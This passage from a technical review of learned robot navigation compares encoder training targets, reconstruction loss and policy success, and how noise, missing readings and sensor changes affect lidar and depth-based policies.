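1. Divide each range by 10 m, and set missing returns and anything further away to zero.
2. Convert each direction and range into a position relative to the robot.
3. Mark that position as occupied in a black-and-white image of 320 × 320 pixels.

The image covers 20 × 20 m, so each pixel is 6.25 cm wide. Missing returns have a range of zero, which places them at the robot's own position, so they create no false obstacles elsewhere in the image. But the image does not distinguish free space from space the lidar failed to measure.

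The list encoder used for comparison read the list of ranges directly, with circular padding and with missing values replaced by the average of their neighbours. Gebauer and Bennewitz converted its reconstructions into the same kind of picture to measure the errors. The table gives averages per scan, with the list encoder's result before the arrow and the picture encoder's after it.

| Scans | Squared error | False occupied pixels | Missed occupied pixels |
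|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated room | 474.9 → 240.3 | 266.9 → 240.0 | 238.1 → 242.1 |
| Cluttered simulated rooms | 622.0 → 299.1 | 290.3 → 265.9 | 305.9 → 305.2 |
| Real building | 532.5 → 164.3 | 622.8 → 158.5 | 219.6 → 159.7 |

The squared error roughly halved in simulation and fell by more than two thirds on real scans. But in the simulated rooms the picture encoder missed about as many occupied pixels as before, and these misses are the errors most likely to cause a crash.

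Reinforcement learning used only the simple room, a rectangle with a single pole, where the robot had to reach the pole without hitting a wall. At each step, the policy proposed a position up to 2 m away along each axis, and the simulator moved the robot straight there if the way was clear. The policies solved the task with either encoder, over ten training runs each. Those using the more accurate encoder learned more slowly, and their rewards sometimes dropped for several rounds after they had mastered the task. Raising β, the weight on the VAE's compression term, did not help.

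Halving the reconstruction error does not guarantee better learning. The lower error may not have caused the slower learning, because the encoders also differed in their input and architecture. The experiment also gives little evidence about steering through clutter, because the task had only one pole, and that pole was the goal. Training and testing used the same simulated sensor, so the experiment did not test robustness to a change of sensor.

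### Similar accuracy, half the success

*DeRep* makes a better-controlled comparison because its pretrained encoders differ only in their training target. The researchers trained three PPO policies on each frozen encoder. They also trained a new depth decoder for each one, which gives a reconstruction loss even for the encoder that was not trained to reproduce depth.

| Encoder's training target | Reconstruction loss | Success, familiar setting | Success, concave obstacles | Success, strongest corruption |
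|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, plain autoencoder | 0.0012 | 67.3% | 31.2% | 35.0% |
| Depth, VAE | 0.0022 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 44.8% |
| Map of reachable places | 0.0043 | 68.7% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| Depth and map | 0.0021 | 84.0% | 52.5% | 50.1% |

The VAE and the encoder trained on both targets reconstruct depth almost equally well, but a policy using one succeeds twice as often as a policy using the other. The plain autoencoder has by far the lowest reconstruction loss, but the success rate of the policy using it is 17 points below that of the best policy.

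Reconstruction can still be useful. Adding depth to the map target raised success in the familiar setting from 68.7% to 84.0%, perhaps because the map leaves out details that help in steering. The map mattered most in the scene shift to concave obstacles, L-shaped and U-shaped structures that were absent from training, because a robot often has to take a long detour around them. Under the strongest corruption, which is a sensor shift, the encoder with the worst reconstruction loss had the highest success rate. Some results varied by 10 to 17 points between training runs, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences.

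*DeRep* also includes a test that predicted success better than reconstruction loss did. The test uses a linear function of the latent vector, the drone's velocity and the goal to predict where an expert with privileged information would fly over the next 16 steps. The prediction error was lowest for the encoder trained on both targets, followed by the map encoder, the plain autoencoder and the VAE, which is also their order of success in the familiar setting. Four encoders are too few to establish a rule, but the test is easy to run because it needs only recorded expert flights.

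### RangeNav and the missing pits

In *RangeNav*, Foo, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked the same question for a 3D lidar on a four-legged robot with wheels. They arranged each scan as a range image, with one row for each of the lidar's 32 beams and one column for each horizontal direction. To make training scans, they combined six simulated depth images taken around one position into a 3D point cloud, then assigned each point to a cell of the range image by its direction. If several points fell into the same cell, they kept the nearest.

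They then corrupt the scan before the encoder receives it:

- Each beam gets its own random offset, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, which shifts an entire row of the image.
- Each reading gets random noise that grows with distance and near the edges of objects.
- Some readings disappear, more often at long range, and whole blocks go missing to imitate parts of the robot that obstruct the view.
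- Stick-shaped artefacts imitate returns from bars and thin poles close to the sensor.

The software sets missing returns to the maximum range of 20 m. Finally, it keeps the nearest value in each group of five columns, reducing 900 columns to 180, and takes the logarithm of one plus the range so that differences at short range count for more.

The encoder has only 183,000 parameters. Its convolutions are wider than they are tall, to suit the shape of the image, and wrap around where the scan's ends meet. The encoder reduces 5,760 input numbers to 3,072, so it compresses far less than the drone encoders do.

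Foo and colleagues trained three versions of this encoder. The first only reconstructed the clean scan. The second also labelled each return as one of eight classes, such as terrain, vegetation, structure or vehicle. The full version did both and produced a top-down map of the free space, obstacles and ground height in a 40 × 40 m area. The map includes places hidden from the lidar, which requires privileged information from the simulator.

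They froze each encoder and used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent policy with it in simulated mazes, pillar fields, stairs and pits. They tested the policy on 1,024 fixed routes per environment, including four realistic scenes not used in training. The last column gives results for a policy they trained under similar conditions with a forward depth camera.

| Test setting | Scan only | Scan and labels | Scan, labels and map | Depth camera |
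|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments, average | 63.43% | 88.50% | 95.46% | 95.36% |
| Pits | 26.76% | 82.13% | 92.09% | 91.11% |
| Held-out scenes, average | 49.44% | 67.43% | 73.17% | 72.95% |
| Start beside a wall | 61.52% | 85.94% | 88.87% | 79.98% |
| Moving pedestrians | 63.18% | 78.03% | 79.49% | 77.64% |

The largest gain was on pits. Few beams reach the ground near the robot, so the edge of a pit makes up only a small part of the scan. Foo and colleagues suggest that the many easier returns dominate the reconstruction loss, as the background does in the pole example. The latent vector here had 3,072 numbers, so a larger latent vector does not by itself solve the problem.

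The held-out scenes test only a scene shift, because the simulated lidar stays the same. They come from the same collection as the encoder's training images, so they may have been more familiar to the encoder than to the policy. The labels did not help in every scene. In a market, one of the four scenes, success fell from 69.92% to 68.07% when the encoder learned the labels, then rose to 73.54% with the map.

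Foo and colleagues also tried a much larger network, with 5.8 million parameters. Its reconstruction loss was lower than their small encoder's (0.028 against 0.047), but its policy succeeded in fewer runs (70.46% against 92.38%). Both success rates come from the training environments after a third of the usual training. The result shows that choosing an encoder by its reconstruction loss can lead to a much less successful policy. It isn't evidence that accurate reconstruction does harm, because the networks differ in design as well as size.

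*Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) uses similar targets for the lidar and depth camera of a humanoid robot. Its VAEs learn to reproduce depth and 3D position, to label ground, obstacles, stairs and ramps, and to mark which pixels are valid. The last target requires the latent vector to record where the sensor has no measurement. A loss that skips invalid pixels does not require this.

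### Lidar against a forward depth camera

RangeNav's lidar and depth camera policies had almost the same average success, but they failed in different places. The depth camera policy did better on stairs, among pillars and in a scene with abandoned cables, where its success rate was 88.57%, compared with 81.45% for lidar. Its dense image probably captures steps and low or thin objects that fall between lidar beams.

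The lidar policy did better when obstacles were outside the camera's view. When the robot started about 10 cm from a wall, the depth policy often steered it into obstacles at its side. In the training environments, the lidar policy also reached the goal 1.38 seconds sooner on average, partly because it could recognise dead ends earlier. Each policy had its own encoder, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of the sensor alone.

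Foo and colleagues list several limits. Sparse beams can miss thin or low obstacles, and reducing the scan to 180 columns can discard fine structure. On the real robot, a box blocked part of the lidar's view, and they masked the entire rear 120° sector. The policy reacts to moving people without predicting their paths. The range image's size also depends on the lidar's beam count, field of view and resolution, so a different lidar may require resampling the scans or training a new encoder.

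### Keeping only the nearest distance

If most of a reading is irrelevant to collisions, a simple rule may be able to replace the encoder. *Move, Don't Think* (Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train a simulated humanoid to dodge balls thrown at it from 2 to 3 m away. The robot's body carried 64 distance sensors, each with an 8 × 8 grid of rays. The paper compared several ways of presenting these readings to the policy. The table gives the median number of training rounds for sensors with a range of 2 m.

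| Input to the policy | Numbers | Rounds to 10% success | Rounds to 25% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 4,096 | 2,970 | over 3,000 |
| Learned latent vector | 512 | 1,613 | 2,082 |
| Nearest distance from each sensor | 64 | 770 | 1,026 |
| Exact position of the ball | 3 | 338 | 427 |

The nearest distance omits the ball's direction within a sensor's view. The policy can still tell roughly where the ball is from which sensors detect it, and it learned about twice as fast with this distance as with the latent vector. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had designed the latent vector's encoder to reconstruct nearby objects more accurately. They had found that mean squared error blurs these objects, because most pixels show only empty space, so they used a loss that gives returns closer than 1.6 m ten times the weight.

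The study measures how quickly a policy reaches a modest success rate, not how safe the final policy is. The policy network was also deliberately small, with two layers of 32 units, which may favour short inputs. The sensors had no noise or delay.

That last assumption matters for a rule that keeps the smallest of 64 values. If each ray had an independent 1% chance of a false near return, a sensor would report a false nearest distance 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). RangeNav takes the minimum of only five readings, so its rate would be 5% under the same assumption. Using the nearest distance is a promising way to avoid missing small obstacles, but false near returns could easily make it useless.

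### Pretraining without reconstruction

An encoder can also learn without reconstructing its input. *DeFM* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) trained one by self-distillation on 60 million real, simulated and estimated depth images from 18 datasets. This method uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student receives a cropped or partly hidden version of an image and has to match the teacher's output for another version of it. The altered images include random noise and missing pixels, so the student has to produce similar outputs despite them.

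The navigation experiment compared a small, frozen version of the DeFM encoder with a VAE trained on the same images, using each to train a policy for a robot with wheeled legs. In the training environment, the success rates were 90.31% with DeFM and 90.23% with the VAE. The VAE policy also did nearly as well in three unfamiliar simulated scenes, where DeFM led by 3.0, 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points. Those gaps could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 100 routes run three times, although DeFM also had fewer collisions in all three scenes.

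The DeFM policy still had trouble with wires, poles and mesh. Patel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small input image, which was 64 pixels wide. If the image covers 87°, each pixel spans 1.36°, more than the full width of the pole in the earlier example. If shrinking the image removes an obstacle, no choice of training target can restore it.

Their test of a sensor shift gave a very different result, but it concerned grasping, not navigation. A robot arm learned to pick up objects by imitating a teacher with privileged information. The training images contained speckles, random noise, missing pixels and stick-shaped artefacts. The test used a different noise model, based on the Kinect depth camera, that distorts distances and object edges. Scores are relative to the teacher's success rate.

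| Encoder | Frozen, training noise | Frozen, Kinect noise | Trained further, training noise | Trained further, Kinect noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | – | – | 0.777 | 0.725 |
| VAE | 0.689 | 0.022 | 0.811 | 0.038 |
| DeFM | 0.809 | 0.486 | 0.894 | 0.876 |

With a new sensor, the frozen VAE lost almost all its success, and further training on the task did not prevent this. Frozen DeFM lost 40% of its score. An encoder with no pretraining lost only 7%, so pretraining does not guarantee robustness to a new sensor. Patel and colleagues think the policy may have adapted too closely to the features that a frozen encoder produces for the training images.

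VAEs do not always fail when the sensor changes. In *DeRep*, policies using the VAE performed poorly, but they succeeded about as often under the strongest corruption as on clean images. That corruption combined random noise, missing pixels and coarser depth values. The Kinect model instead concentrates some of its errors at edges, and grasping may depend on edges more than flying does.

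## How far does performance fall when readings are noisy or missing?

A policy that almost always reaches its goal can fail almost every time when half of its depth image is blanked. Sawant and colleagues measured this drop in a simulated drone and built an encoder that avoids most of it by also using a grayscale image. Losses are much smaller in other tests, partly because the faults are milder and partly because systems differ in how they use the readings.

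### A drone that reads depth and grayscale images

The simulated drone has to cross a room 10 to 12 m long and 5 to 8 m wide that contains floating panels, plates and thin rods. A policy trained with PPO flies the drone at up to 2 m/s. The simulator adds obstacles when more than 70% of runs succeed and removes them when fewer than 30% do.

The encoder has one branch for the depth image and another for the grayscale image. Shared layers merge their outputs into 64 latent numbers, and a decoder uses these to rebuild only the depth image. During training, the depth input has square patches missing, but the decoder has to reproduce the complete depth image. The encoder can therefore reduce the reconstruction error by using the grayscale image to infer the missing depths, or by extrapolating from the depth around each patch.

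The loss is

loss = E‖D(z) − I‖² + λ · MMD( p(z), N(0, 1) ),

where I is the complete depth image, D(z) is the decoder's output and λ sets the weight of the last term. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far the latent vectors of all the images, taken together, are from a standard normal distribution. It uses a similarity score k, which is high for two vectors that lie close together:

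MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(z, y)].

Here z and z′ are the latent vectors of two different images, and y and y′ are random draws from the standard normal distribution. If the two distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

A network trained this way is a Wasserstein autoencoder. A VAE's KL term applies to each image separately, whereas the MMD term applies only to the whole collection, so each image can keep its own precise vector. The MMD term still penalizes an encoder that gives every image the same vector.

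Sawant and colleagues trained two versions of this encoder on simulated indoor scenes. For the first, patches covered 25 to 50% of every depth image. For the second, half the images stayed clean and the rest had 20 to 50% of their area covered. The second version was more accurate at every level of missing data, and they chose it for the drone. Its mean squared error rose from 0.0060 on clean images to 0.0080 with half the image missing, while the first version's error was 0.0085 even on clean images.

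The policy also trained with patches. At each training step, some of the simulated drones received depth images half covered by random squares 1 to 30 pixels wide. The test used the same kind of squares but left them in place for the whole run. The grayscale image stayed clean throughout.

### Results with half the depth image missing

The baseline was the Deep Collision Encoder, which learns how far the whole drone can travel in each direction. Sawant and colleagues used it with a policy they trained on depth images without patches. The baseline also used 64 latent numbers. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

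| Depth image | Obstacles | Baseline success | Baseline timeout | Baseline crash | Joint encoder success | Joint encoder timeout | Joint encoder crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 99.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 91.05 | 0.43 | 8.53 |
| Clean | 5 | 94.00 | 2.88 | 3.19 | 85.30 | 1.71 | 13.00 |
| Clean | 10 | 91.02 | 3.74 | 5.25 | 78.10 | 2.32 | 19.58 |
| Clean | 15 | 85.79 | 5.09 | 9.12 | 71.51 | 2.50 | 25.99 |
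| Clean | 20 | 74.84 | 9.51 | 15.65 | 66.93 | 2.88 | 30.19 |
| Half missing | 0 | 0.28 | 72.24 | 27.48 | 86.02 | 4.64 | 9.34 |
| Half missing | 5 | 0.14 | 65.65 | 34.21 | 78.25 | 1.74 | 20.01 |
| Half missing | 10 | 0.04 | 58.27 | 41.69 | 68.10 | 1.94 | 29.97 |
| Half missing | 15 | 0.04 | 51.10 | 48.86 | 43.20 | 6.58 | 50.22 |
| Half missing | 20 | 0.00 | 47.34 | 52.66 | 32.79 | 6.59 | 60.62 |

Even in a room with no obstacles, where the drone could hit only the walls and floor, 72% of the baseline's runs timed out and 27% ended in a crash. The patches probably looked like nearby obstacles or produced latent vectors unlike those in the policy's training, since the drone should have flown on to the goal if they had looked like free space. Some runs may have timed out only because the drone was slow, as the ten-second limit requires an average speed of nearly 1 m/s in the longer rooms.

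The joint encoder's advantage shrank as obstacles were added. With the patches, it kept 94% of its clean success rate with no obstacles and 87% with 10, but only 60% with 15 and 49% with 20. A patch usually hides a piece of wall in a sparse room, but is more likely to hide something in the drone's path when the room is cluttered. With 15 or 20 obstacles, the joint encoder crashed more often than the baseline because it kept flying where many of the baseline's drones made no progress.

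The joint encoder also did worse on clean images at every level. With 20 obstacles it crashed in 30% of runs, almost twice the baseline's rate. Sawant and colleagues attribute this to the latent vector, whose 64 numbers have to describe two images instead of one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the decoder rebuilds only depth, so the loss doesn't favor storing grayscale details that don't help predict depth.

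The training target may matter more. Unlike the joint encoder, the baseline's encoder learns to widen obstacles. The rods in this test are only 10 cm wide, and widening greatly improved success among thin obstacles in Hong and colleagues' tests. Training on damaged images may also have made the policy less precise on clean ones.

The choice between the joint encoder and the baseline depends on how often the depth camera fails. With 10 obstacles, the joint encoder succeeds 12.9 percentage points less often than the baseline on clean images, but 68.1 points more often when half the depth image is missing. It therefore reaches the goal more often overall if at least 16% of runs have this damage, but crashes less often overall only if at least 55% do. With 20 obstacles, it crashes more often than the baseline in both conditions.

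### Why the cause of the improvement is unclear

The joint encoder had a second, grayscale image, and the encoder and its policy had both trained on patches. The baseline had neither advantage. The test therefore can't show whether the drone used the grayscale image to see what was in the gaps or had mainly learned to tolerate them. Testing a depth-only encoder trained on patches would separate the two explanations, as would blanking the grayscale image during the test.

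The joint encoder's policy had also trained on square patches of the same sizes, covering the same share of the image, though those patches did not stay in place for a whole run. The results therefore show how well it handled a fault similar to those in its training. A fault of another shape, or one that also affected the grayscale camera, might do more harm.

Sawant and colleagues also leave unclear how much missing data the baseline saw in training. They describe its depth images as uncorrupted throughout training, but they also report following the original training protocol. In that protocol, Kulkarni and Alexis marked random pixels as invalid when training the encoder and added noise to the simulated images when training the policy. If the baseline's training included these steps, its failure shows that training on scattered missing pixels does not prepare an encoder for large missing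 patches. Otherwise, the baseline was weaker than the published system.

Scattered missing pixels are much easier to fill in than missing patches. If each pixel independently has a 50% chance of going missing, the chance that a 3 × 3 block is entirely empty is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, so nearly every missing pixel has a valid neighbour. If the missing half instead forms patches 30 pixels wide, the nearest valid pixel to the centre of a patch is about 15 pixels away, and a patch can hide a whole obstacle.

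On clean images, the baseline's success rates were within four percentage points of the original system's, so poor training in general probably doesn't explain its collapse.

### Seven flights with a degraded depth camera

Sawant and colleagues then tested the joint encoder on a real drone in a corridor 28 m long and 4 m wide. The drone made seven flights toward a goal 24 m ahead, each with a different layout of five or six upright panels in the way. The team limited the climb angle so that the drone had to steer around the panels instead of flying over them.

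The drone reached the goal every time, in 18.8 to 23.4 seconds, at an average speed of 1.1 to 1.3 m/s. With the camera's infrared projector switched off, an average of 25.0% to 29.6% of depth pixels were degraded in each flight. The share briefly reached 61% in one flight.

The real gaps depended on the scene and could coincide with an obstacle, while the simulated squares were placed at random. The flights therefore tested the policy on a fault it had not been trained on in exactly that form, although the real gaps affected a smaller part of the image on average.

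No baseline flew the same course, so the flights don't show that the drone needed the grayscale camera. Seven successes are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a system that succeeds 65% of the time would complete seven flights in a row about one time in 20.

### How the loss grows with the strength of the fault

*DeRep* tests policies at intermediate levels of image damage. The mildest level has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 1% of pixels missing and 32 possible depth values. The strongest has noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, 10% of pixels missing and eight possible depth values. If the noise applies to the scaled images, where values from 0 to 1 cover 5 m, its standard deviation rises from 5 to 50 cm. The table gives the policies' success rates.

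| Encoder | Clean | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together with the policy | 33.5% | 12.8% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Frozen, VAE | 43.0% | 43.2% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Frozen, plain autoencoder | 67.3% | 65.2% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| Frozen, map of reachable places | 68.7% | 68.4% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| Frozen, depth and map | 84.0% | 86.5% | 74.5% | 50.1% |

Mild damage had almost no effect on the policies with frozen encoders, but the success rate of the policy with a jointly trained encoder fell by more than half. Even without damage, that policy performed poorly and its results varied by 19 points between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the result does not support the idea that training an encoder for the task makes it robust.

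The best encoder also depends on the level of damage. The one trained on depth and the map led by a wide margin on clean and mildly damaged images, but under strong damage it fell behind the one trained on the map alone. Testing at a single level could therefore lead engineers to choose the wrong encoder. Because all three faults get worse together, we can't tell from the results which one caused the drop in performance.

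Even very small gaps in depth images can hurt a policy trained without them. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) tested robot manipulation policies that learn by imitation. Policies trained on depth images without holes lost between 3.6 and 10.1 percentage points of success when 0.5% of the pixels were missing. With as many holes as the real camera produces, two of the three policies scored 14.2 and 27.1 points below a policy that had never used depth. The third scored 4.1 points below it, a difference that could be due to chance.

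A walking robot in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) coped much better than the manipulation policies. Removing depth points or replacing them with random ones did not lower its success rate, even beyond the amounts used in training, and sometimes raised it slightly. The paper attributes this to the robot moving more cautiously, because fewer usable points make more of the ground uncertain. Switching off a whole camera caused trouble where the robot had to climb high obstacles. The walking policy was trained with missing and false points, which probably explains much of the difference.

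### Noise and gaps harm different systems

In *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters*, Tan and Lam (2026) tested noise and missing pixels separately. Their system does not use reinforcement learning. It uses geometry to turn each depth image into a top-down map, and small networks trained on example paths then choose a nearby target and a route to it. They compared it with NavDP, a much larger network that learns to generate paths directly from images. The table shows each system's success rate as a percentage of its own rate on clean images, over 101 runs in simulated homes.

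| Fault | Tan and Lam's system | NavDP |
|---|---|---|
| Depth noise, standard deviation 0.02z² | 100 | 95 |
| Depth noise, standard deviation 0.05z² | 19 | 92 |
| The same, after a 3 × 3 median filter | 100 | 92 |
| 10% of depth pixels missing | 100 | 95 |
| 30% of depth pixels missing | 91 | 61 |
| Colour image darkened to 40% | 100 | 95 |
| Noise in the colour image | 100 | 95 |

Here z is the distance in metres, so the stronger noise has a standard deviation of 20 cm at 2 m and 80 cm at 4 m. Differences of five points amount to about three runs and mean little, so the large losses are more informative. Strong noise ruined Tan and Lam's system but hardly affected NavDP, while losing 30% of the pixels did far more harm to NavDP.

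Tan and Lam trace their system's failure to the step that calculates the map. If each pixel's distance is off by a different amount, a flat wall becomes a cloud of points, and some of them land in the free space in front of it. The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in its 3 × 3 block. For independent normal errors on a flat surface, this reduces the standard deviation to about 41%, so 0.05z² becomes roughly 0.02z². The system had lost no performance at that noise level, which explains why the filter restored it completely. The filter would not help inside a large patch of missing readings, where all nine pixels are missing.

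A larger test used a noise model based on a real depth camera, the Intel RealSense D435. It included two other planners, iPlanner and ViPlanner, whose networks propose points along a path. The table gives success rates before and after adding the noise.

| System | Homes | Commercial buildings | Easy clutter | Hard clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Lam | 51.4% → 51.4% | 70.6% → 71.6% | 91.6% → 93.2% | 84.8% → 86.3% |
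| NavDP | 57.2% → 54.4% | 72.7% → 67.1% | 93.4% → 93.3% | 89.3% → 88.6% |
| iPlanner | 39.5% → 39.9% | 53.9% → 53.7% | 90.3% → 79.6% | 82.4% → 67.4% |
| ViPlanner | 42.6% → 36.9% | 64.3% → 56.5% | 81.4% → 25.6% | 60.6% → 17.1% |

With the same noise, ViPlanner's performance fell by 6 points in homes and 56 points in easy clutter. A robustness figure from one type of scene may therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same robot and fault.

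*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between the effects of noise and missing data in systems that search for a named object or follow written instructions. The success rate of L3MVN, which uses depth to build a map, fell from 50% to 2% with Gaussian noise and to 25% with missing data. The success rate of ETPNav, whose network predicts possible destinations directly from depth, fell from 56% to 53% with noise and to 37% with missing data.

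| System | Use of depth | Success kept with strong noise | Success kept with missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Lam | Map by geometry | 19% | 91% |
| L3MVN | Map | 4% | 50% |
| NavDP | Network | 92% | 61% |
| ETPNav | Network | 95% | 66% |

In both studies, noise harmed the systems that build a map more than the networks that take depth images directly as input, while missing pixels harmed the networks more. A plausible reason is that a mapping system can leave out pixels that have no distance, while a network has to process whatever number replaces them. A network's convolutions can also average out independent noise. Neither study tested this explanation, and each set the strength of the noise and the share of missing pixels separately, so a milder version of either fault could change these results.

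Jiang and colleagues also tested two other depth faults. Multipath errors, which occur when light bounces off several surfaces on its way back to a time-of-flight camera, cut L3MVN's success rate from 50% to 34%. Rounding the distances to fewer values left L3MVN's rate almost unchanged at 51%, but lowered ETPNav's from 65% to 48% on another set of instructions.

### Noise added to obstacle positions

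Some tests of sensor noise give the policy data about each obstacle directly instead of a scan. Hart and Okhrin (2022), in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, trained a policy to avoid up to three moving obstacles. The policy receives six numbers for each one: its distance, its speed, two angles, how close it will come, and when it will be closest. These numbers replace the sensor and encoder, so the test covers only the policy.

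Hart and Okhrin multiplied every input by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.15. At the highest noise level, the policy still solved a majority of the test scenarios. They call the loss in performance marginal in their abstract, but solving a majority of scenarios is not enough to support that claim.

This kind of noise also has the least effect on the most dangerous obstacles. It shifts an obstacle 20 m away by about 3 m, but one 8 m away by only 1.2 m. If an obstacle is heading straight for the robot, its predicted closest distance is zero, and it stays zero because the noise only multiplies it by a factor. The noise cannot hide an obstacle or create a false one, so the result is little evidence of how a robot would perform if its lidar missed a glass door.

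*Embodied-Navigator* (2026) tests similar noise on a system that follows spoken-style instructions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowered its success rate from 66.2% to 63.4%. The noise affects the distance of only one pixel, the point the system has chosen to move to, and the software moves that point to the nearest free space if it lands on an obstacle. The test therefore leaves out most of the ways bad depth readings could cause a collision.

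### RobustNav: a damaged camera beside a clean depth sensor

An earlier benchmark, *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), tested reinforcement learning with faults in the colour camera instead. Its agents used a version of PPO to learn to reach given coordinates in simulated apartments. Some agents received only colour images, and others also received depth. The visual encoder was a frozen network pretrained to recognise objects in photographs.

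Each fault was applied to the colour images in 1,100 test runs, while the depth images were left clean. The table also shows how often the same type of network recognised the object in a photograph with each fault.

| Fault | Object recognition | Navigation with colour only | Navigation with colour and clean depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Motion blur | 10.1% | 95.7% | 99.4% |
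| Low light | 35.8% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Cracked lens | 57.7% | 82.1% | 95.7% |
| Out of focus | 9.4% | 75.9% | 99.1% |
| Speckle noise | 7.8% | 67.4% | 98.7% |
| Narrower view | 45.4% | 42.5% | 89.1% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 19.7% | 33.6% | 98.9% |

Speckle noise harmed object recognition most, while dirt or water on the lens harmed navigation most. Motion blur ruined recognition but lowered the navigating agent's performance by only three points. Recognition accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how a fault will affect a robot's movement, just as reconstruction error doesn't reliably predict success.

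Clean depth protected the agents from nearly every fault. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that agents with depth rely much less on colour. Sawant and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which depth failed and grayscale stayed clean. Neither experiment damaged both images at once, as darkness or a dirty shared window might.

A separate test of a map-building agent showed that adding depth does not always give this protection. With no other noise, the version with depth succeeded in 92.5% of runs with a clean lens and 94.8% with a dirty one. Under the noisier conditions of a 2020 competition, dirt on the lens cut its success rate from 65.9% to 41.6%.

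Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested remedies for the agent with only a colour camera. Training with randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images raised success with the narrower view from 42.5% to 71.7%, but lowered it with dirt on the lens from 33.6% to 23.9%. Another method, in which the encoder kept learning in the damaged setting by predicting how far its input image had been rotated, raised success with dirt on the lens to 61.1%. Further training on the navigation task itself, with the dirt present, raised it to 91.8%, so the damaged images still contained most of the information the agent needed.

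In these experiments, a collision only made the attempted movement fail, and the agent could continue to the goal. The success rates therefore do not show how many runs were free of collisions. The number of failed movements generally rose with the faults.

### Which faults cost most

For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the largest losses came from faults that hid whole regions of the view. Patches covering half the depth image reduced the Deep Collision Encoder's success rate to almost zero, and dirt on the lens harmed the colour-only agents more than speckle noise did. Independent noise is easier to remove because neighbouring pixels still carry information about the same surface, but it can still be disastrous for a system that turns every pixel into a point on a map.

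These losses can't be compared directly across studies. *DeRep* counts a run as a success only if the drone reaches the goal without any collision, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues let an agent hit a wall and continue. The faults also have no common scale. Losing 10% of pixels at random is a different problem from losing one square of the same total area, and the effect depends on whether such gaps occurred in training.

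The evidence on depth noise and missing depth comes mostly from different systems. Sawant and colleagues tested patches, Hart and Okhrin tested noise without a scan, and *DeRep* combined noise with missing pixels. The studies that tested the two faults separately used systems trained without reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain whether a PPO policy with a frozen encoder would show the same difference between the effects of noise and missing depth.

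## What happens when the sensor is replaced, moved or partly blocked?

A new or moved sensor can change what every number in a scan means, while noise and gaps spoil individual readings. Most policies receive a lidar scan as a list of ranges without directions, and learn during training which direction each place in the list represents. Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2020) explain in *Learn to Navigate Maplessly with Varied LiDAR Configurations* that this ties the network to the lidar's position, field of view and angular resolution.

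Software can correct some changes of sensor but not others.

| Change | Effect on the policy's input | Can software correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer beams | Readings end up in the wrong places in the list | Yes, but not the wider gaps between beams |
| Narrower field of view | Some places have no reading | No |
| Longer maximum range | The same scaled number means a different distance | Yes |
| Lidar moved forward or sideways | Directions shift, most of all for near obstacles | Mostly, unless the new position hides a surface |
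| 2D lidar raised or lowered | The scan cuts through the scene at another height | No |

Replacing or moving a lidar can cause large errors. Suppose the policy was trained with a 5 m lidar and the software divides each range by the lidar's maximum. An obstacle 3 m away becomes 0.6 with that lidar but 0.1 with a 30 m replacement, and 0.1 corresponded to 50 cm in training. Moving a lidar 15 cm forward makes an obstacle 50 cm to the left of the robot's centre appear 17° further back.

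### Feeding 180 readings to a network trained on 360

Suppose a network was trained on 360 lidar readings, one per degree, counted anticlockwise from straight ahead. The new lidar also covers the full circle but measures only every 2°, so it gives 180 readings. A simple way to bring the list up to 360 is to add 180 copies of the maximum range at the end.

This puts nearly every reading in the wrong direction. A post 40° to the left is reading number 20, so the network treats it as 20° to the left. A wall directly to the right, at 270°, is reading number 135 and appears behind the robot on its left. The added values replace the readings for the robot's entire right side, which now looks empty, so the robot could turn right and hit the wall.

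Resampling corrects the directions to within 1°, or about 9 cm at a distance of 5 m, by copying each reading into two neighbouring places. Filling the extra places with averages of neighbouring readings instead would create false points at the edges of objects, like the flying pixels in a depth camera's images.

Resampling cannot recover what the lidar missed. At 5 m, the old beams were 9 cm apart, so at least one always hit a pole 10 cm wide. The new beams are 17 cm apart, so the pole can fall between them.

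The right correction also depends on which directions the lidar's 180 readings cover. If they cover only the front half of the circle at 1° spacing, copying each one would stretch that half around the whole robot. Each reading should instead stay at its original angle, and the rear half needs a filler value. A blocked sector, like the masked one on Foo and colleagues' robot, also needs a filler value.

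### Giving the policy points instead of a list

Zhang, Liu and Zhang avoid the problem of list positions by giving the policy a set of points. The software converts each return at distance d and angle α, measured from the robot's centre and heading, into

p = ( sin α / d, cos α / d ).

The direction is now part of the input, so the order and number of points no longer matter. The network then processes the set in three steps:

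1. It applies the same small layer to every point, producing a list of features for each.
2. It multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the goal and the robot's velocity. This gate can suppress obstacles that are irrelevant to the route.
3. A further layer produces 20 features per point, and the network keeps the largest value of each feature over all the points.

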